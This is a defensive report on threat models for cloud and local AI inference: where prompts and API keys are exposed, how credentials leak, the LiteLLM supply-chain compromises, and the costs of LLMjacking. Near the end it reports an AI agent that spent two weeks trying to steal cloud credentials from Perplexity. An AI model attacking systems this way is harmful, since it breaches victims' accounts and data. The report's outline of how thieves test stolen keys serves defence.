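# Threat models for cloud and local deployment of AI inference services

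## The path of a request in cloud and local inference

Inference means running a trained AI model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, on an input (the prompt) to get an output. In a cloud deployment, inference happens on servers that a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs and the user reaches over the internet. In a local deployment, it happens on hardware that the user or their organisation controls, such as a desktop computer or an on-premises server. Self-hosting on a rented server falls between the two, since the user runs the model and its software but a cloud company owns the machine.

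*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, sorts deployments in almost the same way, into on-premises, on-device, on-cloud and hybrid. The hybrid class includes programs that a user installs on a laptop but that send the heavy computation to a server elsewhere, so installing a program locally does not mean that inference is local.

Choosing between cloud and local inference changes who can access a prompt. The usual privacy argument for running a model locally is that a provider cannot read a prompt it never receives. The argument is sound, but the provider is only one of several potential attackers.

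A lawyer might paste a confidential draft agreement to buy a company into an AI program and ask whether the buyer can still withdraw if the seller loses its largest customer. The contract, the question and the answer all need protection. So does the secret that identifies the firm's account to the service, since a stranger who has it can spend the firm's money. The answer also has to arrive unaltered, because changing a "no" to a "yes" on the way back would give the lawyer the wrong legal advice.

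### Through a provider's servers

The request starts in a client program on the lawyer's laptop, perhaps a browser tab or a word processor plug-in, where the text has to be readable. The program packs the contract and the question into a request and attaches a credential, usually an API key or an access token. An API key is a long-lived secret string that identifies a paying account and typically works until somebody revokes it. An access token is a secret that a service issues after a login or an authorisation, and it stands in for the user, usually for a limited time. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) describes how a program gets an access token. The account owner gives approval, and an authorisation server issues a token with a set duration and a scope, which defines what the token can be used for. The token in their example expires after 3,600 seconds.

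Keys and tokens of this sort are normally bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them. The server checks that the credential is valid but not who is sending it. The client sends the credential in a line of the request that begins "Authorization: Bearer". Jones and Hardt wrote this scheme to accept bearer tokens from any source, and many AI services take API keys in the same line.

Before the request leaves the laptop, the client sets up an encrypted connection with TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard, sets out three properties: the client can verify which server it has reached, only the two endpoints can see the data, and nobody can change the data without detection. These properties are meant to hold even against an attacker who completely controls the network. So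 nobody on the lawyer's Wi-Fi, or anywhere else between the two endpoints, can read the contract or the credential.

The TLS standard has two limits that matter a good deal for AI services. TLS does not hide the length of the data it carries, so an observer can still see how much is sent and when. It also requires the server, but not the client, to prove its identity. The lawyer's program can therefore verify that it has reached the provider, but the provider cannot identify the caller until it decrypts the request and reads the credential inside. The provider then relies on that credential to identify the caller, even though it is a string of characters that anyone can copy.

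Many organisations put a gateway (also called a router, relay or proxy) between their programs and the provider, so that they can switch between models or pay one bill. The laptop's TLS connection then ends at this server, which decrypts the request, including the whole contract, and forwards it to the provider over a second TLS connection. The laptop presents one credential to the gateway, and the gateway presents another to the provider. Even when TLS works perfectly on both connections, the gateway's operator can copy everything, and the laptop cannot detect this because it verified only the gateway's identity.

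At the provider's end, a front server accepts the connection, decrypts it and checks the credential. Another company may run this server. As of November 2026, OpenAI's documentation on customer data listed Cloudflare, a separate network company, as the service that terminates the TLS connection and decrypts requests to OpenAI's regional addresses for the United States and Europe. If a lawyer sends a contract to one of those addresses, the first machine outside the law firm to hold it in readable form may therefore belong to Cloudflare.

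The front server passes the request to an inference server, which splits the text into text tokens. These are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and produces, and are unrelated to access tokens. The model processes them and produces the answer one text token at a time. In ordinary cloud inference, the provider's machines handle all of this in readable form. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this exposure. After answering, the server may keep the model's intermediate results for the opening part of the prompt in a prefix cache, which saves time on later prompts that begin the same way. OpenAI's prefix cache holds these results in encrypted form on the machines with the graphics processors for up to 24 hours.

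OpenAI keeps logs to detect abuse, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default and longer where the law requires it. Some features store more, such as its Conversations interface, which keeps the exchange until the customer deletes it. Customers can also apply for zero data retention. If they are approved, under the terms in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps no prompts or answers after processing and its staff cannot review them, except for images that its systems flag as possible child abuse material.

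Anthropic's retention rules depend on the model. Under its *Covered Models*, Anthropic by default keeps prompts and answers from its Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days on every platform, although eligible customers can temporarily use Fable with zero retention. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff cannot access this data by default. A small set of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled path, for example after an automated system has flagged it. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. If a firm uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using other companies' models, Amazon also becomes a party to the request. A setting described in AWS's *Data retention* determines whether Amazon stores the text or shares it with the model's maker.

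These measures are policies, probably good ones, that limit who reads the contract after the model has answered and for how long. But the provider's machines still had the text in readable form, and the lawyer has no ordinary way to check what happened to it there.

The answer returns by the same route and can be read at the same points: the inference server, the logs, the front server, the gateway if there is one, and the laptop. Services often send it in small pieces as the model produces them. TLS leaves sizes and timing visible, and these reveal more than they would if the answer were sent all at once.

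### Through a server in the building, or a program on the laptop

If the firm instead runs a model on its own server, the laptop sends much the same request to a different address, and there is no provider or internet leg. The text is readable on the laptop, on the server and in whatever logs the server keeps. The firm's own administrators have the access that the provider's staff had before. The text is also readable on the office network unless someone has set up TLS. Authentication also depends on the setup, since the server may require an API key or accept requests from anyone who can connect to it.

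A request takes the shortest path when a program such as LM Studio or Ollama runs the model on the laptop. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) traces a prompt through such a setup. A server component on the same machine receives the prompt as a web request, unpacks it, and fits it into a chat template, which marks where the user's words begin and end. It then splits the result into tokens and passes them to the model. The software makes a new copy of the text at several of these stages.

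To find out what happened to the copies, Ibrahim and colleagues put a unique random marker in each prompt and searched the server's memory after the model answered. They found 13 or 14 readable copies every time. When a piece of text outgrows its reserved memory, the program moves it to a larger space and releases the old one without erasing it. Short-lived working copies from the other stages are also released without being erased, so no single bug was responsible. Moving part of the model onto a graphics card did not help, because the copying happens in main memory before and around the card's work. After the server process ended, they found no markers in the memory regions they examined.

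The two programs differed in what they wrote to disk. In the LM Studio installation tested, the default settings wrote prompts to a plain log file, where the markers were still readable days later. Switching off one setting and restarting the program stopped this logging. Ollama left no prompts in the files searched. Neither program sent a prompt off the machine, which supports the basic claim for local inference. Over 205 monitored sessions, Ollama made no outside connection that could be attributed to inference. These results cover particular versions and settings, so they do not establish a general ranking of the two products.

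On this path the client may present no credential at all. The lawyer's login to the laptop protects the contract, but it doesn't stop other programs running under the same login. Such a program can read a log file in the lawyer's own folders. Reading another program's memory is harder because some operating systems block it by default.

### The attackers

A threat model states what is to be protected and from whom, what the attacker can do, and what is trusted. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* divides the work into four questions: what the system is, what can go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether the result is good enough. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) gives another purpose that is often forgotten, which is to put some threats explicitly out of scope. An attacker with enough time and money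 can break nearly any system, so a model that excludes nothing gives no guidance.

In their threat model for cloud inference, Huang and colleagues aim to protect the client's prompts and answers from the provider, and the provider's model from the client. They assume that the provider is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it runs the service as agreed but studies whatever passes through it. They trust a sealed virtual machine whose software the client can verify remotely. They leave out physical attacks, side channels (leaks through size, timing and other by-products), compromised suppliers, denial of service, and a provider that breaks the agreed procedure.

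Eight attackers cover the ground for AI inference.

- A passive observer of the network reads traffic and changes nothing. It could be a stranger on the same Wi-Fi or an internet company. Barnes, writing for the Internet Architecture Board, describes the extreme case, an observer who can compromise communications across the whole internet without detection.
- An active interceptor also writes to the network, and so can alter or drop messages, or pose as the server.
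- A credential thief gets hold of a key or an access token, by whatever route, and uses it from somewhere else.
- A gateway operator reads and forwards requests as a matter of course.
- The provider or its staff run the machines on which inference happens. On a rented server, the company that owns the hardware takes this place.
- Another user of the same server has a valid credential and tries to learn about other people's prompts. Ibrahim and colleagues give this attacker the ordinary interface and nothing else, with no access to the server's memory or files.
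- An internet scanner tries addresses in bulk, looking for servers that answer strangers, and usually has no particular victim in mind.
- Another program on the user's machine runs under the same login as the client. A browser extension or a plug-in for a code editor would do.

One person can have several of these roles. For example, a gateway operator who saves the keys that pass through and later uses them is also a credential thief.

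Rescorla and Korver describe the standard threat model of the internet as one in which the attacker has nearly complete control of the communications channel but the machines at either end are uncompromised. TLS defends well against such an attacker. But only the passive observer and the active interceptor attack from the channel. Encryption in transit does little against the other six, who work at the endpoints or use the service's ordinary interface, either with a credential or where none is required.

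### Control and reach

"Local" can mean that the user controls the machine or that other machines can't reach it over a network. The two often go together, so confusing them usually does little harm, but it can do a lot when they don't. A laptop program that accepts connections only from the laptop itself is local in both senses. If a setting is changed so that it accepts connections from elsewhere, the owner still controls the machine, but anyone on the same network may be able to send it prompts. If it can also be reached from the internet, it is an exposed server, whether or not the owner intended that.

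Self-hosting on a rented server ranks differently on control and reach. Control is mostly the user's, because the law firm picks the model, decides what to log and issues the keys. But the cloud company still runs the hardware and could read the server's memory, unless the machine is of the sealed kind that Huang and colleagues rely on. On reach, the setup is much closer to a cloud service. The firm's staff connect over the internet, so the server has to accept outside connections, and the firm has to decide who else can try to connect. The login to the cloud account is a second credential that could be lost, and it gives control of the whole machine.

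How useful a stolen key is also depends on where the service can be reached from. A thief can normally use a key to a provider's service from anywhere in the world, but can't use a key to the office server without getting onto the office network.

Moia and colleagues treat sharing as a separate design choice, because several people or programs can share one model in any of these deployments, even on a single device.

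The table shows who is in a position to attack, but not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. The last column assumes one user and a program that accepts connections only from the laptop it runs on.

| Attacker | Cloud service | Rented server | Server on the premises | Program on one laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive observer | yes | yes | on the office network | no |
| Active interceptor | yes | yes | on the office network | no |
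| Credential thief | yes | yes | if able to reach the server | no |
| Gateway operator | if there is a gateway | if there is a gateway | if there is a gateway | no |
| Provider or its staff | yes | yes, as owner of the hardware | no | no |
| Another user of the server | yes | if people share it | if people share it | no |
| Internet scanner | no, without a credential | yes, unless a firewall blocks it | only if exposed | no |
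| Another program on the user's machine | yes | yes | yes | yes |

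## How credentials for cloud AI services leak

A cloud AI service identifies the customer by the secret in each request. Any program that calls the service unattended needs a copy of that secret in a form it can read, because nobody is there to type a password.

Suppose the law firm hires a developer to build its own contract-review tool. The developer saves an API key in a settings file on a laptop and pastes it into a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. The build system, which tests and packages the program, needs a copy to run the tests, and the server that runs the finished tool needs another. The developer then sends the key over Slack to a colleague whose tests are failing. Most of this is ordinary practice, and it leaves the firm with at least five copies of the key.

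In November 2025 a malware campaign known as Shai-Hulud 2 planted malicious code in packages on npm, a public store of JavaScript software, and stole secrets from the machines that installed them. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), by GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, includes a rescan of the data from 6,943 of these machines. The machines held 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Most of the machines (59%) were build runners, which build and test software for a whole team, rather than personal laptops.

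Keys also end up in logs, because anything that records whole requests records the keys in them. LiteLLM (2026), which makes a widely used open-source gateway of the same name, reported such a fault in March 2026. When a customer's own content filter returned the full request, the gateway could copy the "Authorization" header, including the key, into its spending logs and monitoring data.

### Keys committed to public repositories

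Programmers usually keep code in a repository, which stores every saved change (a commit). A key leaks when a developer writes it into the code, or forgets to exclude the settings file that contains it, and then uploads the commit to a public repository on a site such as GitHub. Deleting the key in a later commit doesn't help much, because the repository keeps the older version. Many AI keys begin with a recognisable prefix, so a program that watches new commits can find them quickly.

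GitGuardian scans public commits on GitHub for secrets. In 2025 it found 28.65 million new ones, including 1,275,105 for AI services, 81% more than the year before. The AI-service secrets included 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

These numbers are large, but they count strings that look like keys. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that a vendor's figure of this sort is not a census, since it depends on what the detectors cover and how the vendor removes duplicates, and that detecting a key does not show it was live. The growth rate also needs caution, because GitGuardian added many detectors for AI services during 2025, and some of the rise probably comes from recognising keys that it would earlier have filed as generic. Public commits also grew by 43%, so there was more code in which to find keys.

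GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets on public GitHub in settings files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. It tested them, and 2,117 (8.8%) worked. Many opened databases and search services, not models. Official setup guides are part of the cause, because several popular ones include instructions to put the key directly in the file.

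Keys can keep working for years. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and over 64% still worked. That sample covers every kind of credential, so the share for AI keys could differ.

In 2025, 3.2% of public commits made with Anthropic's Claude Code contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The Claude Code commits were also about twice as long for much of the year, which gave them more room for mistakes. By December, their leak rate had fallen to roughly the human level.

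### Keys shipped inside apps

An app that calls an AI provider directly has to give its API key to every phone or browser that runs it. TLS protects the key from strangers on the network but not from the app's user, who controls one end of the connection. The user can set the phone to trust a certificate they created, route the traffic through a program that decrypts it, and read the key.

For *Mind your key*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,092 AI-related iPhone apps from the US App Store and kept the 444 whose AI features testers could use without paying. The testers sent a fixed prompt from each app, captured the request, and replayed it with a harmless message to see whether the server would accept it. In 282 apps (64%), the traffic exposed a way to use the AI service.

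Help Net Security's *Hundreds of AI-powered iOS apps found exposing credentials* reports that only 54 of those 282 apps exposed the provider's API key in readable form. Another 136 exposed a reusable access token, and the remaining 92 had a server that forwarded requests to a model without asking for any credential. Gao and colleagues rate 146 of the apps as fully exploitable, which matches the combined number with a readable key or an open server. Three months after they told the developers, 28% of the apps had fixed the problem.

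Web pages leak keys in much the same way. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched a September 2025 archive of everything a browser loads when it opens the front pages of about 10 million sites. They tested candidate keys for 14 services with harmless requests to the providers and found 1,748 working credentials, including 181 OpenAI keys on 256 sites. Another 856 strings had the form of an OpenAI key but no longer worked, mostly because someone had revoked or replaced them. From older copies of the same pages, Demir and colleagues estimated that working credentials had been public for 12 months on average, though OpenAI keys had been public for less time. The true total is certainly higher, since they looked only at front pages and 14 services.

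Credentials usually leak when a build tool merges a website's code and settings into one large JavaScript file, called a bundle, which every visitor downloads. This exposes the key even if a careful developer kept it in a separate settings file. Of the exposures that Demir and colleagues found in JavaScript, 62% were in bundles, so a scan of the source code might have missed them.

For years, Google told developers that the keys for services such as Google Maps were safe to publish because they only identified a project. But if someone later enabled Gemini, Google's AI model, for the same project, a Maps key that developers had published in line with this guidance could also give access to Gemini. Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* describes a search of a November 2025 web archive that found 2,863 live keys with this unintended access, including one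 on a Google product's website.

Studies of Android apps give much larger figures, but these may include credentials that don't give access to AI services. ThaiCERT's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini AI Access* (2026) mentions a count of over 35,000 Google keys of this format in about 250,000 apps. A key gives access to Gemini only if its project has Gemini switched on, so some of these keys may not work for it. According to TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data*, 72% of the Android AI apps in another study contained a hardcoded "secret". Most of these secrets were for Google Cloud, and they included project identifiers and storage locations, which don't give access to anything by themselves.

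### Settings files on badly protected servers

Keeping keys in a settings file keeps them out of the repository, but the file then sits on the web server, often as plain text. If an administrator puts it in the folder that the server publishes, a stranger can download it. A flaw in the application may also let a visitor read files elsewhere on the machine, or cause the application to print its settings in an error message. Attackers don't need to choose a victim, because they can request the file by its usual name from huge numbers of servers. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 case, documented by the security company Sysdig, in which attackers exploited a web application and stole its AI keys.

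The closest recent measurement comes from GitGuardian, which in 2025 found thousands of privately run code repositories and stores of Docker images (packaged programs with their settings) open to the web without proper authentication. They contained about 80,000 credentials, of which 10,000 worked. The share that worked was higher in the Docker images (15%) than in the repositories (12%), perhaps because the images are closer to what companies actually run. Some owners closed their servers within weeks, but in several cases the keys still worked afterward.

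Dholakia and Jaffer disclosed in *Security Update* that the LiteLLM gateway's code for checking API keys let an attacker inject database commands. Such a flaw is more serious in a gateway than in most software because a gateway's database can hold keys for several providers. An outside researcher had reported the flaw for a reward, and version 1.83.7 fixed it.

### Poisoned packages and the LiteLLM compromise

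Modern programs rely on packages that other people write and publish in public registries. An attacker who can publish a new version of a popular package can run code on every machine that installs it, with the same access to files as the person or build system that started the installation. The code collects keys stored on the machine, including keys that were never exposed publicly. Some of the stolen credentials let the attacker publish more malicious packages, which can steal credentials from more machines.

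The compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 followed this pattern from one project to the next. Programmers use LiteLLM to call many AI providers through one interface, and install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages.

The attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for security holes. Akamai reports that on 19 March a group called TeamPCP used an access token stolen three weeks earlier through a misconfigured automated job in Trivy's GitHub repository. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the attackers then changed the version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on to point to a malicious release, so projects that asked for a familiar version received code that collected credentials.

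According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), running Trivy in LiteLLM's build system exposed the project's publishing token, a long-lived credential that lets its holder upload new versions. The attackers used it to put version 1.82.7 on PyPI on 24 March at 10:39 UTC, and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process, so a developer who read the public source code would have seen nothing wrong.

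LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that version 1.82.7 had malicious code inside the gateway program. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the code ran even if nobody used LiteLLM. The code gathered passwords and keys from settings, logins for remote machines, credentials for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and database passwords. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

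A developer discovered the malicious code because of a bug in it. The code started a new copy of Python, which ran the same file and started another, until his computer ran out of memory. He traced the problem to the new package and published his findings, and word spread within the hour.

Accounts of how long the two poisoned versions were available differ by a factor of four. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and the times in an NHS Digital alert to British health organisations imply just under three hours. PyPI is the best authority because it carried out the quarantine. It received the first malware report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so a quarantine at 40 minutes is unlikely. LiteLLM also advised anyone who had installed the package up to 16:00 UTC to check whether they had a poisoned version.

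The download counts differ because they cover different lengths of time. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the poisoned versions. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 in 46 minutes. That is about 1,000 downloads a minute, compared with PyPI's 800, so the two counts are roughly consistent.

Neither figure is a count of victims, because one build system may download the same package many times a day, and a single download may end up in a program that runs on hundreds of machines. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attack reached over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, but these figures come from an AI-generated summary and deserve less weight than PyPI's. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because that image used fixed versions of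 its components.

### Finding, revoking and replacing keys

Secret scanning is the cheapest defence. GitHub's push protection checks code as a developer uploads it and blocks keys that it recognises. GitGuardian thinks this is part of why the number of secrets per repository has stayed stable while the total has climbed. Scanners can miss keys from new providers because they don't recognise the format yet, and GitGuardian gives the DeepSeek keys as an example. Teams also need to scan bundles after the build, as well as tools such as Slack and Jira, because 28% of the incidents that GitGuardian recorded in 2025 arose entirely outside code.

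Finding a leaked key achieves little unless someone revokes it. When Demir and colleagues notified site owners, half of the exposed credentials disappeared from the pages within two weeks, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%. Schmidt, Schrittwieser and Weippl found the same problem in mobile apps, where developers removed keys from later versions but often forgot to revoke them, according to the University of Vienna's *Distinguished Paper Award ACM CCS 2025*. Some owners are reluctant to revoke a key because a dozen systems may use it, and all of them would stop working at once.

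*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes how a file containing the master key to one of LiteLLM's internal tools was added to a public repository on 27 May. LiteLLM noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found an access token with full control of LiteLLM's code on GitHub. On 21 October the attacker used LiteLLM's own release system to publish a malicious version, 1.107.0. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports an estimated 49,000 downloads.

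Automatic revocation removes the delay in disabling a leaked key. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure respond to some publicly leaked keys by disabling them or alerting the owner, and Google has said it will block leaked keys from accessing Gemini by default. These measures depend on someone finding the key in public. Malware sends stolen keys straight to the thief, so the provider has nothing to detect until the thief uses them.

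The standard advice for apps is to keep the key on the developer's own server, which receives the user's request, adds the key and calls the provider. This hides the key, but Gao and colleagues found 92 open servers where anyone who copied the request could use the model at the developer's expense. The developer had no leaked key to revoke. Other servers issued access tokens that lasted up to 100 years, or accepted expired ones. The server has to check who is asking, issue tokens that expire, and reject them once they have. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* applies a similar idea to AI agents by keeping the keys in a vault, so that they never enter the text the model reads.

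A workload identity is better still, because it leaves the developer with no stored key to paste into a file. The platform running a program has a record of which program it started, so it can give the program a signed statement of its identity, such as "this is the release job for project X". The program sends this statement to the service it wants to use, which checks the signature against a rule the owner set up earlier and returns a short-lived access token. On Amazon's cloud, for example, a program can call the models in Bedrock with the identity of the machine it runs on.

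PyPI offers this to package authors under the name Trusted Publishers, and LiteLLM adopted it after March. With it, the Trivy attackers would have had no long-lived publishing token to steal. It could not stop the October attack, because a workload identity proves which job is making a request and the attacker had taken over the job. LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office, but it had relaxed that rule the same week to release fixes faster. Malware can also steal the temporary credentials themselves, although they expire, unlike an ordinary API key. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, notes that the October version requested these credentials from cloud machines.

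People who install packages have two simple protections: lock files and cooldowns. A lock file fixes the exact version and contents of each package, so new releases aren't installed automatically. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was latest. A cooldown makes the installer ignore releases less than, say, three days old. PyPI stopped the March versions in about two and a half hours and the October one in under two, so either measure would have kept most users safe. However, security fixes also arrive late unless the team makes an exception for them.

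### Credentials in a local installation

A firm that runs a model on its own server needs no provider key for it, and an app that runs its model on the phone doesn't have to ship with one. For someone who uses a single program on a laptop, running the model locally may completely remove the risk of leaking a key.

Larger local installations usually keep some credentials. Hugging Face, the main site for downloadable models, requires an access token for certain models. If a firm's token also allows uploads, a thief could use it to replace models the firm has published there. A system that searches the firm's contracts before answering needs a database password, which may be worth more to a thief than any AI key. Many organisations also keep a key for a cloud model, which they use when the local one is too weak or overloaded.

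The fallback reintroduces the provider key, and often several of them. Cornelißen points out that teams run LiteLLM themselves to put OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and local models behind one interface, so their most valuable keys are stored there. The October malware took provider keys directly from the gateway's database. This time the official Docker images also contained the malware, so customers who had escaped in March were exposed if they updated that day.

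People also tend to be less careful with private systems. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, against 5.6% of public ones. A firm can remove most of its AI credentials if it downloads its models once, deletes the download token and does without a cloud fallback. However, it will still have the database password on a machine that installs packages from the same public registries other firms use.

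## What stolen cloud credentials are used for and what limits the loss

The easiest way to profit from the law firm's stolen API key is to run models on the firm's account and leave the firm with the bill. A stranger who gets hold of the key may do this without any interest in the firm's contracts. Sysdig called this LLMjacking in its May 2024 report on credentials stolen through a vulnerable web application. The term now covers both using and reselling someone else's access to AI models at the account holder's expense.

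What a thief can do depends on the credential. A key from an AI company such as OpenAI mainly lets the thief run inference. A credential for a general cloud account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft may give access to storage, databases and virtual machines. It often gives access to AI models too, because all three companies sell model access through their clouds.

### Testing the key

Thieves collect credentials in bulk, and many don't work or give no access to a model. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026), a study for the monitoring company Datadog, describes tools that sort them. The tools first confirm that an AWS credential works and identify the account's owner. They then look for models available to the account through Amazon Bedrock in several regions, and try to run one. According to *Одно слово «ping» открывает хакерам чужие нейросети* (Antipov, 2026), the test prompt is the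 single word "ping" and the answer is limited to four tokens, so the test costs almost nothing. One tool also checks how much promotional credit the account has left, which helps the thief estimate the account's value.

McCloskey also examined KMON_NOC, a web dashboard that manages stolen credentials and marks those that give access to Bedrock. Machines linked to the dashboard had been trying to get credentials from more than 80 Datadog customers since 31 August. McCloskey could read only the code that runs in the browser and had to infer what the dashboard's server does.

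Thieves test stolen credentials automatically and very quickly. For *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), the security researcher hrbrmstr put fake AWS credentials on decoy servers, in the settings files that thieves usually request, and set up an alert for whenever someone tried one. Over six days, an operator using six rented Google machines took 53 of them, often while posing as an AI company's web crawler, and tried them on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds of each theft.

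Other thieves target a particular company. In early December 2026 Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, disclosed that an AI agent had spent two weeks trying to steal Bedrock credentials from its systems. In *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, Markovic (2026) reports that the agent sent about 48,000 requests in one 13-minute burst. It tried to make Perplexity's servers fetch credentials from the internal service that issues them to cloud machines. It also guessed the names of secret files in storage, making 3,681 failed lookups in 14 hours. Perplexity says none of these attempts worked.

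### Reselling access

Few thieves need this much inference themselves. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google has observed some groups breaking in and others selling the access. The sellers, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", run gateways that pool stolen credentials. Subscribers send prompts to the gateway and never see the keys. When an owner revokes one key, the gateway can switch to another, so the service keeps running.

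The prices are low because the seller pays nothing for inference. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one such service that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left one victim with almost $1 million in charges. The seller would have needed more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to match those charges.

Another marketplace, silver.inc, traded on Telegram and Discord and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency, according to Sysdig. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* puts silver.inc's discount at 40 to 60%. Some of its supply came from unprotected servers that the operators found by scanning the internet, rather than from stolen keys.

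A reseller's low price doesn't prove that the access it sells is stolen. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a reseller called CloseRouter offered the Chinese model GLM at $0.053 per million input text tokens, compared with $1.12 from the official service. But GLM's weights are free to download, so a reseller could be running it on its own machines.

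### What the thefts have cost

The largest published losses come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In some cases, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before anyone revoked access. Sugue adds a case with more than 500,000 calls to models in under eight hours. Google describes six-figure costs building up in "a matter of hours", although TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports them "in six minutes". Companies tend to call in Mandiant when something has gone badly wrong, so a typical theft probably costs much less.

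In several of Google's cases, the attackers turned on the cloud company's AI service in the accounts of victims who had never used it. A firm that uses its cloud account only to host a website can therefore still get a large AI bill.

The security company CrowdStrike investigated a faster attack in May 2026. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, reports that the attacker started with a long-lived cloud key and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, until the service began to throttle them. That is about 1,700 a second, or 100 times the average rate in the case with 500,000 calls. Many of the requests appeared to come from a reseller's customers. CrowdStrike doesn't report the final bill, which is hard to estimate from the number of requests because some were tiny checks that the service was still up.

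CrowdStrike uses a separate term, "cost harvesting", for attackers who run up the bill to hurt the victim. The invoice may look the same as when access is resold, but these attackers have no reason to limit their usage, whereas a reseller wants the account to last.

FortiGuard Labs, Fortinet's security research arm, traced a third case to a leaked AWS key with full administrator rights (Ahmed, September 2026, *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack*). According to Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking*, the attacker created a new user in the victim's account, subscribed to models through Amazon's marketplace and ran them. AWS had no obvious reason to refuse, because an administrator is allowed to do all of this.

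### Estimating the loss

The bill depends on how fast the thief can spend and for how long:

money lost = (spending rate, or the cap if that is lower) × time until revocation

Without a cap, the rate of loss depends on the model's price and the provider's quotas, which limit how much text an account can process per minute. Sysdig's 2024 estimate used Bedrock's quota at the time of 500,000 tokens a minute for Claude 2 and an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens, which comes to $8 a minute. An attacker who used the full quota in four regions all day would run up $46,080 in charges. The PyPI description of *bedrock keys security*, a security tool, gives a more recent worst case of about $18,000 a day per region, based on the price of Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026.

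Google's case gives a much higher but uncertain rate. More than 500,000 calls in under eight hours is at least 17 calls a second. If those calls also produced the bill of almost $1 million, each cost about $2 and the victim was losing around $125,000 an hour. But Sugue reports the calls and the bill separately, without saying that they belong to the same incident. If the eight hours cost nearer $100,000, each call cost about 20 cents, so the $2 figure is best treated as a pessimistic assumption.

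Suppose the law firm caps spending at $2,000 a day and takes three days to notice the theft. At $2 a call and 17 calls a second, the thief reaches each day's cap in about a minute. The firm loses $6,000 instead of the about $9 million it would lose over three days without a cap.

| Spending rate | Loss if revoked after one hour | Loss if revoked after three days |
|---|---|---|
| $18,000 a day (one region, PyPI) | $750 | $54,000 |
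| $46,080 a day (four regions, Sysdig) | $1,920 | $138,240 |
| $100,000 a day (Google Threat Intelligence Group) | about $4,200 | $300,000 |
| 17 calls a second at $2 each | about $125,000 | about $9 million |
| Any of these with a cap of $2,000 a day | at most $2,000 | about $6,000 |

The formula can slightly underestimate the loss because a thief can spend a full day's cap in only part of a day. If the cap resets at midnight and the theft lasts from Monday noon to Thursday noon, the thief can spend the full cap on each of four days, and the firm loses $8,000.

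If a thief uses a model on the firm's own server, the bill hardly changes, because nobody charges the firm per text token. But the thief takes up capacity, so the lawyers wait longer for answers. A rented server also has a fixed price, but anyone with the login to the cloud account can rent more machines, which makes the bill open-ended again.

### Harm beyond the bill

The formula covers only the bill. A theft that costs $6,000 in inference can also expose every contract the firm has.

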